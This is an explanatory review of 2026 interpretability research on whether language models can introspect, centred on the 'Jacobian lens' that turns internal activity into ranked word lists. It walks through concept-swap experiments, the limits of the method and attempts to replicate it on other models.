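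Lindsey's trials cannot show whether a model detects that its activity has been altered or that its state is unusual, because an altered model is also in an unusual state and noticing either would produce the same answers. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated the two in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even after instructions that explained the difference. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's models, which are not open to outsiders. They point out that a very simple rule could detect injections, such as reporting one whenever the activity is unusually strong.

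When a model's reports are used to work out what its activity represents, identifying the concept correctly matters more than detecting a change. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect that something has happened without being able to identify the concept. If so, many of their reports confirm that the experimenter changed something, but not that the planted pattern meant, for example, "shouting".

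Experiments that measure activity instead of planting it have a different weakness, which is that the model may succeed by noticing what the sentences are about, without any access to its own activity. Li Ji-An and colleagues scored a model's activity on many sentences along one direction and labelled each score as high or low. They then showed the model sentences with their labels and asked it to label new ones, which it did fairly well. Singh and colleagues found that a small classifier did as well using only the vectors for the input words, before any layer had processed them. When Singh and colleagues used a direction that matched no obvious property of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

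### From activity to a ranked list of words

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a different approach. Instead of asking a model for a report each time, they worked out which activity generally leads it to say each word. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has two steps:

J = average of (change in final activity ÷ small change in activity at this layer)

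word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the activity pattern at one layer, and W contains the weights that the model normally uses to turn its final activity into a score for every token. J is a table that gives the average effect of a small change in each unit of this layer on each unit of the final layer. The team averaged over 1,000 texts, and over the effects on later words as well as the next one. The full formula also rescales the final activity before applying W. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words for the pattern.

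Suppose both layers have two units. Raising the first unit by 0.01 raises the second final unit by 0.03 in one text and by 0.01 in another, so the average effect is 2 times the change. Raising the second unit by 0.01 raises the first final unit by 0.01 in both texts, so that effect is 1 times the change. There are no other effects. For the pattern (3, 1), the lens then estimates the final activity as (1 × 1, 2 × 3) = (1, 6). If the output weights are (0, 1) for "spider", (1, 0) for "web" and (−1, 0) for "soup", the scores are 6, 1 and −1, so "spider" ranks first.

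An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the output weights directly to the earlier layer. In the example, it gives "web" a score of 3 and "spider" only 1. A blogger called nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains that the logit lens assumes an earlier layer uses its units in the same way as the final layer. This is roughly true near the end of a model but much less true in earlier layers.

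Averaging over later words also matters, because a method that considered only the next word could easily miss activity that affects later ones. Neel Nanda explains this in his invited contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at once, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The retrieved activity makes "basketball" more likely later, when the text reaches a question about sport.

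In each layer, the lens gives each word its own direction, called a lens vector. In the example, the vector for "spider" is (2, 0), because the score for "spider" is twice the first unit's activity. Researchers can therefore both measure and change how strongly a pattern extends along a word's vector.

### Soccer, spiders and France

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the lens's list just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the pattern's strengths along the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" and left the rest of the pattern unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

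In a version of Lindsey's experiment, researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, in which it claimed to have detected an injected thought. They had injected nothing, but the model's most likely next word was "elephant", which was also near the top of the lens's list at a comma in the question. The claim of an injection was false, but the word matched the model's internal activity. When the researchers injected the lens vector for another word, such as "lightning", while the model read the question, the model named that word in most trials.

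These experiments change a word and then find the new word in the answer. A stronger test changes a word that the model never outputs. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must get from webs to spiders and from spiders to 8. "Spider" appears on the lens's list in the middle layers, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Unlike an interchange intervention, this swap copies nothing from another run. Nobody searched for a direction that would change this answer, so the swap is less likely to work through a dormant pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues described.

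On 50 such questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping "8" for "6", as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then counts its legs. If the swap instead changed the answer directly, because the vector for "spider" contains a little of the vector for "8", both swaps should work in the same layers.

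If "France" is a concept that the model can use for many purposes, one change should redirect many answers. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers swapped "France" for "China" in the model's internal activity, in the same way across several prompts. The model's answers changed to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language, Asia for the continent and the yuan for the currency. This shows that the answers to several kinds of question depend on the same direction, but not that they all draw on one stored copy, because the researchers made the swap at every position in the text.

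The France example is one of the more successful ones. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the predicted answer 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly, especially number words. The model may calculate with numbers in some other way, or it may represent them along directions that do not match the words for them.

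### The word-like part of a concept

Gurnee and colleagues also found patterns for concepts without using the lens vectors. They recorded the model's activity before it replied to "Tell me about" a given concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a word-like part, which was the best approximation they could build by adding up 16 lens vectors, and the remainder. They use the term "J-space" for the set of all patterns that can be built by adding up a few lens vectors in this way.

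The word-like part typically held only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, meaning its squared length. The researchers then repeated the experiment in which the model names a sport or some other item, using each part for the swap. They counted a swap as successful if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers. They also ran a similar comparison on 90 two-step questions like the one about the spider, where the predicted answer had to rank first. In those patterns, the word-like part held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

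| What the researchers swapped | Success in naming an item | Success on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The word-like part of the pattern | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the pattern | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the word-like part held at its normal value | 0% | 6% |

The last row matters because later layers could use the rest of the pattern to rebuild the word-like part. When the researchers prevented that, nearly all the remaining effect disappeared.

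The difference between 59 and 5 per cent is partly a result of how the lens works. Lens vectors are constructed to be the directions that affect which words the model produces, so changing them should change the word it names. The team also scaled both parts to the same size before swapping them. A part with 6.5 per cent of the squared length has only about a quarter of the length, so scaling made it nearly four times as strong, relative to the rest, as it normally is. The comparison therefore shows which kind of direction affects reports more for its size, not how much each part contributes in ordinary use.

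The two-step questions are better evidence, because the swapped word is not part of the answer and the formula does not guarantee that a direction for saying "spider" will also affect the number of legs the model gives. If over 90 per cent of a concept's pattern has little effect on what the model reports, a probe could identify the concept very accurately from activity that the report does not depend on.

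### Spanish text and French answers

Even when a word is on the lens's list, the model may not be using it for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal activity. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could tell whether a French sentence had been inserted into the text. The results were similar for all eight passages, and "Spanish" was on the list about equally often in every task.

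The researchers conclude that naming the language and reasoning about it depend on the word-like activity, while writing in it is automatic. That is plausible, but they made the swap only at the words of the question. The model could still use its unaltered activity for the passage, which may be enough to continue in the same language.

Another experiment avoids this problem. To continue text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue such a text, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared on the lens's list. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and it answered 46. Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties, at every position, changed the answer to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines. The model evidently uses the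 line length in both tasks, but the lens detects it in only one.

The researchers also removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position, across a range of layers. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model still classified the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. So the lens misses much of the information a model holds and uses. In the middle layers, the J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activity.

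### What a list of words leaves out

The lens returns words for any activity, even noise, because its formula always ranks the entire vocabulary. In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the top words are mostly meaningless. The researchers also cannot make sense of some lists from later layers. They cannot tell whether these lists come from errors in the averaging, concepts without a suitable word, or something they have failed to recognise.

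It is easy to find a word that fits a story in a list of ten, so a fairer test is to decide beforehand which word should appear. Gurnee and colleagues did this with six sets of prompts that each required a known intermediate step, such as "Mars" on the way to "red". The Jacobian lens ranked these steps higher than the logit lens did in all six sets, though only modestly in two. It was worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next word, so its lists are not simply early versions of the output.

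The lens's predictions may still lean towards what the model is about to say. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) analysed the lens mathematically and concluded that its predictions mostly concern a few concepts and the near future. They also proposed a modified lens that was better at finding the correct intermediate concepts.

The lens is also limited by its vocabulary. It has a vector for each token, and tokens are a poor match for concepts. In another of the commentaries, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long point out that "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may all have separate tokens, while "sheepdog" may have none. They suggest that the lens approximates part of some other set of representations that the model actually works with. If so, the number of active lens vectors, usually about 25, is an unreliable count of ideas.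 When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were on the lens's lists at once, and only one or two in any single layer.

Nanda and two colleagues found an example of how much the vocabulary matters. The Chinese model Qwen 3.6 27B has single tokens for whole phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". The lens listed such tokens when the model read puns, crossword clues and lines that might be poetry. Pushing the activity away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda calls these results preliminary and suspects that English-language models have similar states that no single English token describes.

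Even with a perfect vocabulary, the lens would produce only a list of words. A reader can't tell from "spider", "legs" and "eight" whose legs they are, just as one can't tell who loves whom from the sum of the patterns for "John", "loves" and "Mary". Butlin and his co-authors suggest that a model may have separate representations for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to, which the lens would not distinguish.

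The words on the list behave somewhat like discrete symbols. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activity changed gradually with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to the pattern for one country as the mixture changed, then switched abruptly to the pattern for the other. They measured this both with and without the lens. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache had called for a test of this kind in their commentary. They also note that lens scores are "spiky", with a few words far above the rest, as they would expect of a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. It is still not known whether the model combines these symbols by rules, as it would have to in order to form sentences in thought.

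(Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop the theory of consciousness from which Gurnee and colleagues took the term "global workspace", but the experiments do not settle whether the models have experiences.)

### Repeating the experiments on other models

Nanda's team made its own lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 texts, and tried to repeat the main experiments. Swapping lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on which item the model named. The experiments with several languages and with recognising a misspelt word worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic did not. Nanda thinks this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.

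On two-step questions, which at first seemed to work, swapping the answers was more effective throughout than swapping the intermediate steps. Nanda attributes this to the questions being too easy and relying on pairs such as France and Paris. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for "capital city", swapping countries changes the capital directly, and the model need not have reasoned in two steps. In Claude, the difference in timing between the two swaps counts against this explanation. Nanda accepts that models have a kind of working memory that the lens can partly read, and expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

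*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026) found that the J-spaces of language and vision models approximately match after a rotation, and found a similar match for video models. This makes it less likely that the structure is specific to Claude, but a match between two sets of directions cannot show that either model reasons with them.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not work on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model than Claude or Qwen. Gurnee and colleagues had studied mainly large models and did not know whether small ones have a comparable set of word-like representations, a weaker one, or none.
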